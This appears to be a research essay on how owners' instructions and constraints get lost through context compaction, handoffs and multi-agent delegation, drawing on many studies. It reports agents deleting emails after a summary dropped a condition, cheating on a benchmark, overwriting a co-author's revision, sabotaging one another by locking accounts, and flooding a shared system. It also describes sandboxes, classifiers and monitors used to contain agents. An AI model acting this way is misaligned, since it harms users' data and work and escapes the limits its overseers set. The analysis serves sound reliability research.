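Wang, Zhang and colleagues, whose inbox agent deleted emails after a summary dropped the user's condition, also ran a larger test in which they inserted constraints into long histories and had them summarised. On average, the summarisers kept only 17% of the constraints. In one set of histories, up to about 90% survived when the text was 10,000 tokens long, and the figure fell as the text grew to 100,000. Constraints near the beginning, where an original request appears, usually survived less often than those near the end. Calling a constraint important helped,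 but no wording guaranteed that it would survive.

### Goals survive better than rules

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested mostly small models. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran larger models on jobs lasting several hours. One job was to recreate an existing program from its documentation and behaviour. The prompt contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

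Compacting more often barely changed the quality of the work for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents could reread their files to see what they were building and how far they had got, but the rules existed only in the context. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the instructions for the summary were to include constraints that should persist.

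Salle and colleagues explain the rise by noting that later summaries build on earlier ones that have already lost rules. That is plausible, but the mix of models may also have contributed. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary on average and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. If the runs that reached a tenth summary came mostly from the models that dropped more rules, the average would rise even if the summaries within each run got no worse. The study also doesn't show that lost rules caused cheating, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

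In 44 real programming sessions, the first summary after users had given their instructions did much better, keeping about 81% of 269 constraints. The losses were uneven:

| What the constraint was about | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to do the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

These sessions are probably a better guide to ordinary use than the 17% from artificial histories. They still suggest that an agent asked to lower a cloud bill and keep backups safe is much more likely to neglect the backups than the bill. It could keep cutting costs for hours and appear to remember its task perfectly while neglecting the backups.

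### Putting the original back

If summaries lose rules, a system can store the rules separately and add them back afterwards. Chen copied each rule word for word into the context after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens each time. Violations fell to zero for all seven models. In a separate test, agents with the restored rule still completed 99% of similar actions that the rule allowed, so restoring it didn't make them refuse everything.

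Where the rule starts out also matters. Chen placed the same rules in different parts of the context and measured how much compaction increased violations:

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations |
|---|---|
| System message, which compaction left intact | 0 points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Stored memory loaded into the conversation | 45 points |
| Result returned by a tool | 33 points |

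A rule the owner types into the conversation is therefore at much greater risk than one the developer puts in the system message, unless the software protects both.

The list of constraints that Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept outside the summary also changed models' behaviour. They tested models with questions that had two possible answers, only one of which respected the constraint. Models chose the answer that respected it about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, and 93% to 96% of the time when the list was added.

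Saving the original where agents can look it up may be less effective than putting it back in the context. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and included the file's location in the summary. The agents' work was no better than with ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one set of tasks. The scores measure the quality of the work, so they don't show whether agents went back to the file for their rules.

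Restoring the original goal also assumes that the person still wants it. Suppose that halfway through the quarter, the owner reviews the list of snapshots and says those from a closed test project can be deleted. An agent that receives only the original instruction after each compaction would keep protecting them. The system has to keep the permission with the rule it changes and state that it covers only that project. Otherwise, the next summary may turn it into permission to delete snapshots in general.

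## Does feedback from the work correct drift?

Participants in the fish chains never measured a real fish. In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) studied what changes when learners in a chain can also observe the world themselves. The "cultural ratchet" is the tendency of human knowledge to build up over generations without slipping back.

### Measuring a real fish

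Beppu and Griffiths varied what each learner received from the previous one and whether the learner also saw data from the world. In one version of their model, a learner settles on a hypothesis and produces examples that fit it. The next learner gets those examples mixed with real data and can't tell them apart. In another version, each learner passes on how plausible every hypothesis looks given the evidence so far, and the next learner starts from those judgments.

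Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) report in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* that when learners pass on only examples, the last in the chain does no better than somebody who worked alone with the real data. If learners pass on their beliefs instead, those far down the chain reach the truth, however little data each learner sees.

The fish can illustrate why. Suppose each participant now measures a real fish, whose true width is w, as well as seeing the previous participant's version. This works like the chain in which everyone could see the original, with the measurement in the original's place. If p is the weight on the expectation and q the weight on the measurement, the chain settles at

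x* = (p·μ₀ + q·w) / (p + q)

That is where one person with one measurement would end up. The measurements stop the chain from drifting all the way to μ₀, but they don't accumulate, because every participant mixes in the expectation again.

If participants pass on their beliefs instead, the expectation enters only once and every measurement counts. After n participants the average is

(p·μ₀ + n·q·w) / (p + n·q)

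For a true width of 5.66 cm, an expected width of 3.66 cm, and an expectation that counts as much as one measurement, the two chains compare like this:

| Participant | Passing on a width | Passing on a width and the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.66 cm | 4.66 cm |
| 2 | 4.66 cm | 4.99 cm |
| 5 | 4.66 cm | 5.33 cm |
| 20 | 4.66 cm | 5.56 cm |

Beppu and Griffiths found the same pattern in people trying to learn a function, a rule that links one quantity to another. Groups did no better than individuals when members saw only the real data and each other's examples, but they eventually learned the correct function when members could pass on their theories of how the quantities were related.

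In *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, Bryson (2010) accepted that communicating beliefs speeds up the accumulation of knowledge, but argued that knowledge can accumulate without it. Otherwise, she argued, nobody could explain how people first acquired the ability to communicate beliefs.

In an experiment by Whalen and colleagues, participants had to work out which of eight blocks were "blickets", using a machine that usually lit up for blickets. Each person saw the machine test two, four or six blocks. They also received the previous person's complete answer and knew how many blocks that person had seen tested, but not how sure that person was about each block. Accuracy generally improved over the first few generations and then levelled off, in most conditions short of a perfect score. So an answer passed on without confidence levels can help, at least when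 the recipient knows how much evidence the previous person saw.

Receiving a very poor message can be worse than receiving none. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) simulated learners who each made one observation and passed on their beliefs through a channel that carried a limited number of bits. When the limit was below about 7 bits, later learners did worse than the first, who received no message. Between about 7.5 and 10 bits, chains often improved for a while and then stalled. Above 10 bits, they did almost as well as with perfect communication.

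With a very narrow channel, the next learner receives a belief that all three outcomes are equally likely, held as firmly as if someone had already seen each outcome three times. One new observation changes that belief little. Prystawski and colleagues' learners had to trust the belief they received, whereas an agent can ignore a bad note. Still, Liu's agents, using short notes, also learned less in a chain than alone.

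### What a handoff should contain

For delegation, the model suggests that a report should separate what an agent checked from what it assumed. A storage delegate could write:

> According to the usage records, 41 disks have no machine attached. The old snapshots look unused, but that is a guess based on their age.

If the second sentence said only that the snapshots were unused, the orchestrator would treat a guess as an observation. It might then act on the guess or pass it to the next delegate as a fact. The same problem arises when delegates leave out failed checks. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiment, delegates ran into blocked web pages but didn't mention them, so that feedback never reached the agent that needed it.

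In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) tested what agents should pass on after feedback has corrected their work. They had an agent repair its failed work on each task until the result passed, then gave the record to an agent with a related task. In one set of insurance and consulting tasks, agents that started fresh succeeded on 42 of 100. Agents given the full record of the failed attempt succeeded on 23, and those whose record also included the feedback and the accepted repair succeeded on 67.

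Zhang and Lin found no such benefit in a second set of tasks, drawn from banking, law and consulting. There, agents that received only text succeeded on 45 of 100 tasks with the repaired record and 47 with no record.

They also compared a short summary of the accepted result with the same summary plus the actions and tool outputs that had produced it. Adding the actions and outputs raised successes from 56 to 67 in the first set and from 40 to 52 in the second. This favours including them, although the statistical support is uneven and the second set's result isn't clearly better than starting fresh.

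In one of their cases, a handoff described full-year discounting of future income as approved by the user, but the new task explicitly required mid-year discounting. The agent calculated both versions but chose the one from the handoff, which was wrong. Agents that started fresh got the answer right, and so did agents given the record of the failed attempt, which contained no approval to copy. The feedback had been correct for the earlier task, but the handoff didn't limit it to that task.

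The ability to check a handoff helps only if the agent uses it. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) describes tests in which agents received a corrupted memory but could look up the evidence in an archive. Across three versions of a model, all 34 correct answers came from runs in which the agent used the archive.

### A thousand agents and a proof checker

Mathematics offers unusually good feedback, because proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language that rejects a proof if any step fails to follow. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents used Lean to write the first complete proof of the theorem that a computer can check, which Anthropic published in September 2026.

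The first attempts failed anyway. After some early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They were able to prove things, since about 7% of the substantive lines in the final version came from proofs in these attempts. But they no longer had a shared picture of which statements still needed a proof and how the pieces fitted together, and a checker that accepts or rejects one proof at a time doesn't provide that.

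The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared tree that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, also credits the tree. But the platform made checking faster and finished results easier to find as well, so the tree may not be the only reason the project succeeded.

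Two months later, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported that a much larger Anthropic team had reproduced the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers took 28.7 hours. The researchers gave them the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it to prove, along with the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from the September project.

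The lead divided and assigned the work. Agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a database they could all read. To finish a statement, an agent wrote a proof, checked it with Lean and submitted it to the team's shared code, where a grader checked it again.

If the lead garbles an assignment and a helper tries to prove the wrong thing, the helper wastes some time and perhaps a good deal of computing power. But the 60 statements stay the same, and a proof of something else doesn't count as a proof of any of them, so the misunderstanding needn't change what the team delivers.

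A checked proof also solves the problem that Beppu and Griffiths identified. Once Lean has accepted a result, the next agent receives the proof along with it and can build on the result without needing to know how confident its author was.

Weaker checks may help groups of agents in a similar way. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025), a solution entered the shared memory of a group of language models only if all the peers checking it agreed. The groups improved cumulatively on four sets of reasoning problems. Peers can all make the same mistake, though, especially if they run the same model.

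The Fermat run doesn't measure how well the agents' messages preserved their content. Martin and colleagues describe no comparison run without the grader or the database, and a good result can hide damaged handoffs, as Sun and colleagues found with approvals. The task was also easier to pass on than most, because the researchers had fixed the milestones in advance in exact language. The lead never had to work out what the person who set the task wanted.

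### Twenty edits without a check

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested delegated work with almost no feedback. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, from accounts and recipes to music notation and computer code.

Judging an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided having to create one by pairing each edit with its reverse. In one example, a model splits a charity's ledger into files by type of expense. A fresh session must then merge those files back into one ledger in date order, without seeing the original. If the model did both jobs perfectly, the result would match the original.

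Each test ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, with each trip starting from the output of the last. A program written for each kind of document then scored the result against the original. For a recipe, it checked the ingredients, steps and tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowered the score, but rewriting it as 0.2 kg did not.

These are the average scores for the three best models and one older one, with 100 meaning that nothing was lost:

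| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models therefore lost about 25% on average, and all 19 models together lost about half.

Although the average scores decline smoothly, most of the damage came from occasional round trips that lowered a document's score by at least ten points at once. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of the test runs had at least one such failure by the end. A constant loss per handoff, as in the formula from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, would therefore poorly describe what happens to any one document.

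Results also varied greatly by subject. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a kind of document if it still scored at least 98 after 20 edits. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models met that standard. Python was the only kind of document for which most models did, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for just 11 of the 52. Models did worse on natural language and on specialised formats such as music notation. A separate test of GPT 5.2 on single round trips gives averages for broader groups:

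| Kind of document | Average score after one round trip |
|---|---|
| Science and engineering | 97.3 |
| Code and configuration | 95.6 |
| Creative and media | 94.4 |
| Structured records | 91.5 |
| Everyday documents | 89.9 |

Repetitive documents tended to survive better, and ordinary prose worse.

The reversal method measures how much of a document survives, not how good the edits are, so a model that returned every document unchanged would get a perfect score. Another model judged that 94% of edits were full or partial attempts at the instruction, which rules out widespread cheating. But about one edit in six was only partial, and a partial edit is probably easier to reverse. On the other hand, the test may overstate drift in ordinary use, since few people ask an assistant to rearrange the same ledger 20 times without checking it.

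Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with limited human checking between steps. It reports losses of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, and under 1% on average for Python. It also says real products can reduce the damage with repeated verification, better coordination and tools made for the type of document. That is plausible, but the notes include no experiment that measures how much these would help.

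The results are also getting old. GPT 5.4 dates from March 2026, and there don't seem to be published scores for models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2. The final score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so newer models may well lose much less than 25%.

### Why a proof survived and a ledger didn't

Part of the difference must come from the models, since the November team ran a newer model than any in DELEGATE-52. The tasks also differ in almost every other way. But how the two systems handled mistakes would matter with any model.

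In the Fermat project, a bad proof fails the check and stays out of the finished work, and another agent can try again from the same starting point. In DELEGATE-52, a damaged ledger becomes the starting point for the next session. Nothing that session receives shows that an expense is missing, so even a perfect edit would preserve the damage. DELEGATE-52 is much closer to Bartlett's procedure than most delegation is, because each session receives only the last version.

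Having tools didn't make up for this. Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code. With the tools, the models' scores after 20 edits were about six points lower on average than without them, and GPT 5.4's dropped from 71.5 to 68.3. The Fermat agents also had a file editor and a command line, but they had something to test their work against. An agent that can run code gets useful feedback about a ledger only if someone, perhaps the agent itself, writes a test for it.

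The models in the main experiment couldn't run anything, so feedback from executing code can't explain why Python survived. Training is a better explanation. Laban and colleagues note that models tend to do best in fields where a program can check answers, and thus reward correct ones during training. That training may have made the models reliable enough with code to handle it without feedback during the work.

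Simple tests would have caught some of the damage elsewhere. Counting the ledger entries before and after an edit would reveal a missing expense, and adding up the amounts would catch many wrong ones, but neither test would detect an expense in the wrong category. This limitation matters more as models improve, because the weakest models mostly deleted content while the strongest mostly altered it. For the two Claude 4.6 models, deletions made up only 22% to 27% of the loss, so a count would miss most of it.

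Asking a model to review its own work is a poor substitute for a specific test. In *What to Format and How* (2026), which studied document formatting, repeating tool calls that had clearly failed helped two of four models slightly. Having a model judge its own output made no difference or did slight harm, because models mistook correct formatting for errors and changed it. In *DocOps* (2026), the most common failure was accepting a document that looked right without running the precise checks the task needed.

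### What the cloud bill can't show

Even Lean's feedback is limited, because Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement but doesn't check whether that statement is the theorem people care about. For example, Lean would accept a proof of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covered only exponents divisible by 4, which is far easier to prove. That is why Anthropic also confirmed in September that its statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs.

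Lean also can't detect whether agents stayed within their permissions, so a correct proof would have passed the grader in the November run even if the agents had exceeded them. For that run, Martin and colleagues kept the agents in sandboxes without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions.

In the cloud bill example, suppose a delegate moves the company's website to smaller, cheaper servers without asking the owner. Customers notice that pages load more slowly. The bill is 16% lower, an accurate figure that makes the job look successful.

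The bill would be the same if the owner had approved the move first. "Ask before" is a condition on the order of events, so measuring the result can't show whether the delegate met it. Customer complaints would provide some feedback, but only after the change. Even if the owner liked the new servers, the delegate would still have broken the condition.

With the backups, the feedback points the wrong way. Deleting them lowers the bill, so an agent that repeats whatever saved money will delete more. Each part of the owner's instruction needs its own check:

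| Instruction | What the bill shows | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the bill by about 15% | The size of the saving | The bill |
| This quarter | When the saving began | The bill |
| Never touch the backups | A saving if somebody deletes them | A list of backups from before the work, compared with what is there now |
| Ask before visible changes | Nothing | A record of approval, checked before each change |

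*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives a formula that makes the gap easy to see. If a handoff goes well with probability r, and a check catches a share v of the errors, the probability of getting past that step without an uncaught error becomes

r′ = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − v)

With the 3% error rate assumed earlier, r is 0.97. If checking the billing page catches 90% of mistakes about the size of the saving, r′ is 0.997, and the chance that at least one such mistake goes uncaught over ten handoffs falls from 26.3% to 3.0%. Checking the page never catches a lost approval condition, so v is zero and the chance stays at 26.3%, however often the agents look at the bill. As before, these figures assume that errors at different handoffs are independent.

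*RevGuard* (2026) describes the same kind of gap in shared documents. An agent is asked to change a paper's title while a co-author revises a section of the same file. The agent then saves the version it first read, with the new title, which erases the co-author's revision. The paper compiles and the title is right, so the agent would pass a test of whether it did what it was asked. To catch the mistake, the system must check the edit against a limit on what the agent may change before saving the file.

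The company could do the same with its cloud account by blocking changes to the website until the owner's approval is on record and blocking any deletion of backups. Those checks have to come from the owner's instruction. The Fermat agents all worked toward statements the researchers had written, which the lead couldn't loosen by paraphrasing. If the orchestrator writes its own test for the storage delegate, it will probably start from its own assignment, which said to remove old snapshots, so the test would confirm that the snapshots are gone.

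## Does each extra layer or delegate add drift?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a "conceptual model" in which each handoff loses the same share ε of what the person wanted. The total loss after k handoffs is then 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, or 26.3% for ten handoffs at 3% each.

The reasoning comes from the economics of firms, where managers make decisions on behalf of owners. Even a closely supervised manager sometimes chooses something the owner wouldn't have. The book assumes that AI agents have no interests of their own but argues that their choices still differ from what the person would have chosen, because nobody can write down an objective completely and a delegate may act on information that the person never saw and would have rejected. These problems recur at every handoff, so the book predicts that the losses will add up.

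Each extra layer or delegate may add drift, but the formula holds only if every handoff loses an equal share, each loss is independent of the others, and nothing lost is ever recovered. Each condition has exceptions. In *MasDrift*, almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's losses happened at the first handoff. When an orchestrator writes ten assignments from one plan, its mistakes are unlikely to be independent. One of the research agents restored the missing words "moderate-to-severe" to a question about eczema.

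### Fitting the formula to real chains

The loss of details in Ghafouri and Ferrara's library story levelled off, so a constant loss rate can't fit it. Losing about 5.3% per step would leave a third of the details after 20 steps, as observed, but only 0.4% after 100, when 34% survived.

The documents that Laban and colleagues put through repeated edits also degraded less than they would have at a constant rate of loss. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 94.2 after one round trip. Losing the same share in each of ten round trips would bring the score down to 55, but it ended at 73.1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a constant rate would give 72, but the final score was 80.9. GPT 5.4 and the much weaker GPT 4o also ended above the scores that a constant rate would give.

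Both results make sense if some details, or some documents, are much more fragile than others. The formula could then be right for each detail, with its own ε, but wrong for the total.

Suppose that a third of the details never disappear, and that each of the others has a 20% chance of disappearing at every step. The share left after k handoffs is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.8ᵏ. The table compares this with the constant loss of 5.3%:

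| Handoffs | Constant loss | Fragile and sturdy details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 87% |
| 3 | 85% | 67% |
| 10 | 58% | 40% |
| 20 | 33% | 34% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 33% |

The first three rows are only an illustration, because many rates other than 20% would fit the library story equally well. But they show that a constant rate that fits at step 20 greatly exaggerates the loss in a very long chain and can understate it in a short one.

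For a chain of two or three layers, the separate figures for each kind of detail are more useful than the total. If half of the chains lose a detail within h steps, at a steady rate, then each handoff loses it with probability 1 − 2^(−1/h). Applied to Ghafouri and Ferrara's measurements, this gives:

| Detail in the library story | Steps until half were gone | Left after one handoff | Left after three |
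|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 1 | 50% | 13% |
| The most fragile names and dates | 7 | 91% | 74% |
| The sturdiest names and dates | 57 | 99% | 96% |
| The city and the cost | over 100 | over 99% | over 97% |

An extra layer barely affects sturdy details. Details as fragile as hedges have probably disappeared before the third layer, so removing that layer wouldn't save them. Details in between decline most steadily with depth, losing about nine points per layer at first.

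These rates probably overstate the danger to an assignment, because each copy of the model was told to share only the important parts, and summaries drop bans less often than hedges. Still, if the owner's "ask before" instruction is easily lost, the first handoff is the best place to protect it.

### How deep hierarchies go in practice

Most programming tools keep the chain short. In OpenAI's Codex, an agent can create delegates, but by default those delegates can't create their own. OpenAI's *Subagents* advises developers to keep this limit unless they need more levels. GitHub (2026) announced nested delegates for VS Code, a widely used code editor, in its March releases, but the setting is off by default, according to GitHub's *Agents and Subagents*. In Claude Managed Agents, which runs agents on Anthropic's servers, delegation is always one level deep.

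Claude Code allows deeper chains, with up to three layers of delegates below the main conversation by default, and users can change the limit. At a 3% loss per handoff, the formula gives a total loss of 8.7% for a three-layer chain. The textbook example of ten agents in a row would exceed the default limit in every one of these products.

These limits show only what the products allow. The companies also give reasons for them other than drift, so the limits aren't evidence that deep chains drift. OpenAI warns that deeper nesting can turn one broad instruction into repeated waves of new agents, which uses more tokens and time. GitHub says it made its command-line agent delegate less often because delegating adds coordination, tool calls and waiting.

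Some rules also bypass the handoffs. In Codex, delegates inherit the restrictions the user set for the session, and if an action needs new approval but the system can't ask the user, the action fails. In Claude Code, when a delegate needs permission for an action, a message from another agent doesn't count as the user's approval. If the owner's software company had set up its cloud account so that deleting a backup triggers a permission request, the rule would hold at any depth, however badly the orchestrator had paraphrased it.

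Each extra layer makes it harder for a delegate's question to reach the user. Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user questions from every delegate except forks. If a third-layer delegate can't tell whether old snapshots count as backups, it can only raise the question in its report. Two other delegates and the main agent must then pass the question up before the owner sees it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that each handoff grant no more authority than the one before. This limits the damage an agent can do when it misunderstands its task, but it doesn't prevent the misunderstanding. For example, a storage delegate with no access to the website can't slow the website down, but its job requires permission to delete disks, so it can still delete the wrong ones.

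### When extra agents remove errors

Later agents can also repair earlier mistakes. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) followed errors through 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three. The first agent wrote an answer on one of ten subjects, such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version.

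The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, using reference facts and a judging model. A higher score meant more hallucination, or plausible statements that the facts don't support. The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three.

So answers that passed through more agents contained fewer unsupported claims. From one agent to the next, 54.6% of the tracked claims became correct or less wrong, while only 7.3% got worse. But part of the improvement came from leaving things out, because another 15.2% either disappeared or were "overcorrected", which includes true claims that the next agent distorted or needlessly removed. Factual accuracy, scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in chains of three agents.

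Another part came from the choice of models. LLaMA-3-70B's average score across all its answers is identical, to six decimal places, to the average for the last agent in chains of three, and GPT-5.3's average likewise matches the first agent's. So GPT-5.3 apparently always went first in the main experiment and LLaMA always went third, which means a better last model could produce the same drop as a longer chain.

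A smaller test of all six possible orders helps separate the effect of position from the effect of the model. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, well below the score of about 0.42 that it got when it went first. Chains that ended with LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271. By that comparison, a little over half of the drop comes from writing last, with earlier answers to build on, and the rest comes from using LLaMA as the last model.

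Jamshidi and colleagues also propose a compounding formula of their own. If hⱼ is the hallucination score of agent j, the share of information left after three agents is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)

With their average scores, the formula gives 27%. They don't test it, and it fits poorly with an experiment in which every agent could still read the whole prompt. They planned chains of five and seven agents but report no results for those lengths, so it isn't clear whether the improvement would continue.

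Later agents' ability to correct factual errors probably wouldn't carry over to assignments without help. A later agent can correct a wrong date for the fall of Rome because it knows the right one, but it could recover a lost approval condition only by reading the owner's request.

### A simulation of deep teams

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) reports that simulated teams with two levels, a router and its specialists, were more stable than flat teams and teams with three or more levels. This is not direct evidence against deep delegation, because no agents ran. Rath simulated 847 workflows, with behaviour meant to resemble GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, and derived the correct answers from the simulation's own settings.

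Rath attributes the result to drift accumulating across the layers of deep hierarchies. The paper doesn't describe how its simulation represents depth, so readers can't tell whether the result simply reflects an assumption built into the model.

The other figures have the same problem, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. Their p-values, all below 0.001, show only that two groups of simulated runs differ, and more runs would shrink the p-values further. Rath does call the results projections, and the ranking of team structures is a reasonable hypothesis to test on real agents.

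In *MasDrift*, which used real models, Qwen3.7 Plus broke approval conditions far more often under three levels of supervisors than alone, although the conditions rarely got lost. A deep team might therefore behave worse even if its instructions don't drift. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because a deep team differs from a single agent in many other ways.

### Thirty agents and one branch name

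Teams can grow much faster in breadth than in depth. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, each agent can have five active delegates by default. Three full layers would contain 155 delegates, but no instruction would pass through more than three handoffs.

This makes the k in the formula ambiguous. At 3% per handoff, an instruction has an 8.7% chance of being damaged on its way to any given delegate in the bottom layer. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 155 handoffs goes wrong would be 99%.

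They are unlikely to be. In one experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same moment. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of changes to the code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, the agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

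According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their model, context and surrounding software, so when these are similar, the agents behave similarly. Delegates of one orchestrator are often very similar. Their assignments come from the same plan, and in Claude Code a user-defined delegate runs by default on the same model as the agent that created it.

This weakens the usual argument for asking several delegates the same question. Suppose an orchestrator asks five delegates whether old snapshots count as backups and accepts the majority's answer. Each delegate alone would be wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistake, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, so asking five is no better than asking one.

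Real teams probably fall somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that all the delegates share a single judgement, p the chance that this judgement is wrong, and mₙ the chance that a majority of n independent delegates is wrong. The chance of a wrong answer is then

c·p + (1 − c)·mₙ

With c at 50%, the team of five is wrong 12.9% of the time. Adding delegates brings mₙ closer to zero, as long as each delegate is right more often than not. It doesn't change c·p, so even a team of a thousand would be wrong 10% of the time. Using several different models should lower c, but it won't help if the orchestrator left the same fact out of every assignment.

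When delegates do different parts of a job, there is no vote to correct anyone. Take ten delegates, each with a 3% chance of not being told the rule about backups:

| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one delegate misses the rule | 26.3% | 3% |
| Chance that all ten miss it | practically 0% | 3% |
| Average number that miss it | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Sharing makes the error rarer, but when it does happen, every delegate makes it. That is a bad tradeoff for backups, because companies keep several copies so that they can lose one and still recover. A shared error is also harder to catch. If one delegate in ten proposes deleting snapshots, the orchestrator may notice the outlier, but if all ten propose it, there is no outlier to notice.

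A choice can also be harmless when one agent makes it but disastrous when many do. When Anthropic had agents compete for a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with about 30 automatic requests per second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### Facts that only one agent has

Giving each delegate different information makes them less alike, but then someone has to combine it. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were each known to only one agent. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

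A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were correct about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models between 17% and 36%. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from dividing the facts among agents that didn't share them or didn't give them enough weight.

Anthropic designed the scenarios to mislead, and the agents voted as equals instead of reporting to an orchestrator. An orchestrator could do as well as the single agent if the reports it received contained the facts. Suppose three delegates conclude that a group of disks is safe to delete, but a fourth finds a contract that requires the company to keep them. The orchestrator would see three votes against one if the reports contained only conclusions, but the other three reports would hardly matter if the fourth mentioned the contract.

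Extra agents can help a lot when they don't depend on one another. Anthropic had a team of 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and gave them a forum for sharing findings. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, while agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21. The larger team used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. The cost per flaw was similar in the parts both groups searched. If one agent missed a flaw, the others could still carry on.

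Writing one program together is harder. As teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, a smaller share of their proposed changes made it into the shared code, and the share fell especially steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 did well while its agents worked on the same files. The trouble another delegate causes therefore depends on the model and how closely the work is connected, as well as the number of agents.

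Delegates can also come into conflict when each follows its assignment exactly. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model it tested, the agents soon took the others' work for deliberate interference and began to sabotage it, for example by locking one another's accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most either ended by force or didn't end. Comparing each assignment with what the delegate did would show no drift, because the conflict was between the assignments.

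### How many failures are losses between agents?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to count the causes of failure, suggests that lost messages were a small part of the problem. It sorted the failures of several multi-agent systems into 14 kinds. Agents withholding information or ignoring what another agent had told them accounted for less than 3% of all failures. Roughly a third of failures were classed as misalignment between agents, but the most common kind in that class was an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen without a second agent.

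These systems ran on models from around the time of GPT-4o, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. They also classify failures by what went wrong in the transcript, which may not be the original cause. For example, more than a tenth of the failures involved an agent disobeying its task, but some of those agents may have received a distorted version of the task.

Anthropic's more recent *Building agents* (2026) suggests that many teams didn't need the handoffs. It reports that in several companies' systems, a single agent with "skills" frequently did better work than a team of specialised delegates, often faster and for less money. Skills are sets of instructions that an agent loads only when it needs them. The single agent also did better than a design with every instruction in a single prompt, so having fewer agents wasn't enough by itself.

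Lost instructions may explain only part of the difference. One company with a dozen specialised delegates struggled to give customers a consistent experience, and the extra steps made its service slow. Both problems can arise even when every instruction is passed on unchanged. Anthropic also found that companies often gave each department its own delegate, so the agents were organised by department instead of by the structure of the work.

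Anthropic still recommends delegates when a single agent's context is full enough to measurably worsen its work, when tasks can run in parallel and their details can be discarded afterwards, or when one agent has conflicting instructions or trouble choosing among its tools. Reading the usage records of several thousand disks fits the first two cases. The delegates would need no permission to delete anything, and the orchestrator could spot-check their lists against the records. Deciding which disks to delete takes much less reading, so the agent with the owner's instruction in its context can do that itself.
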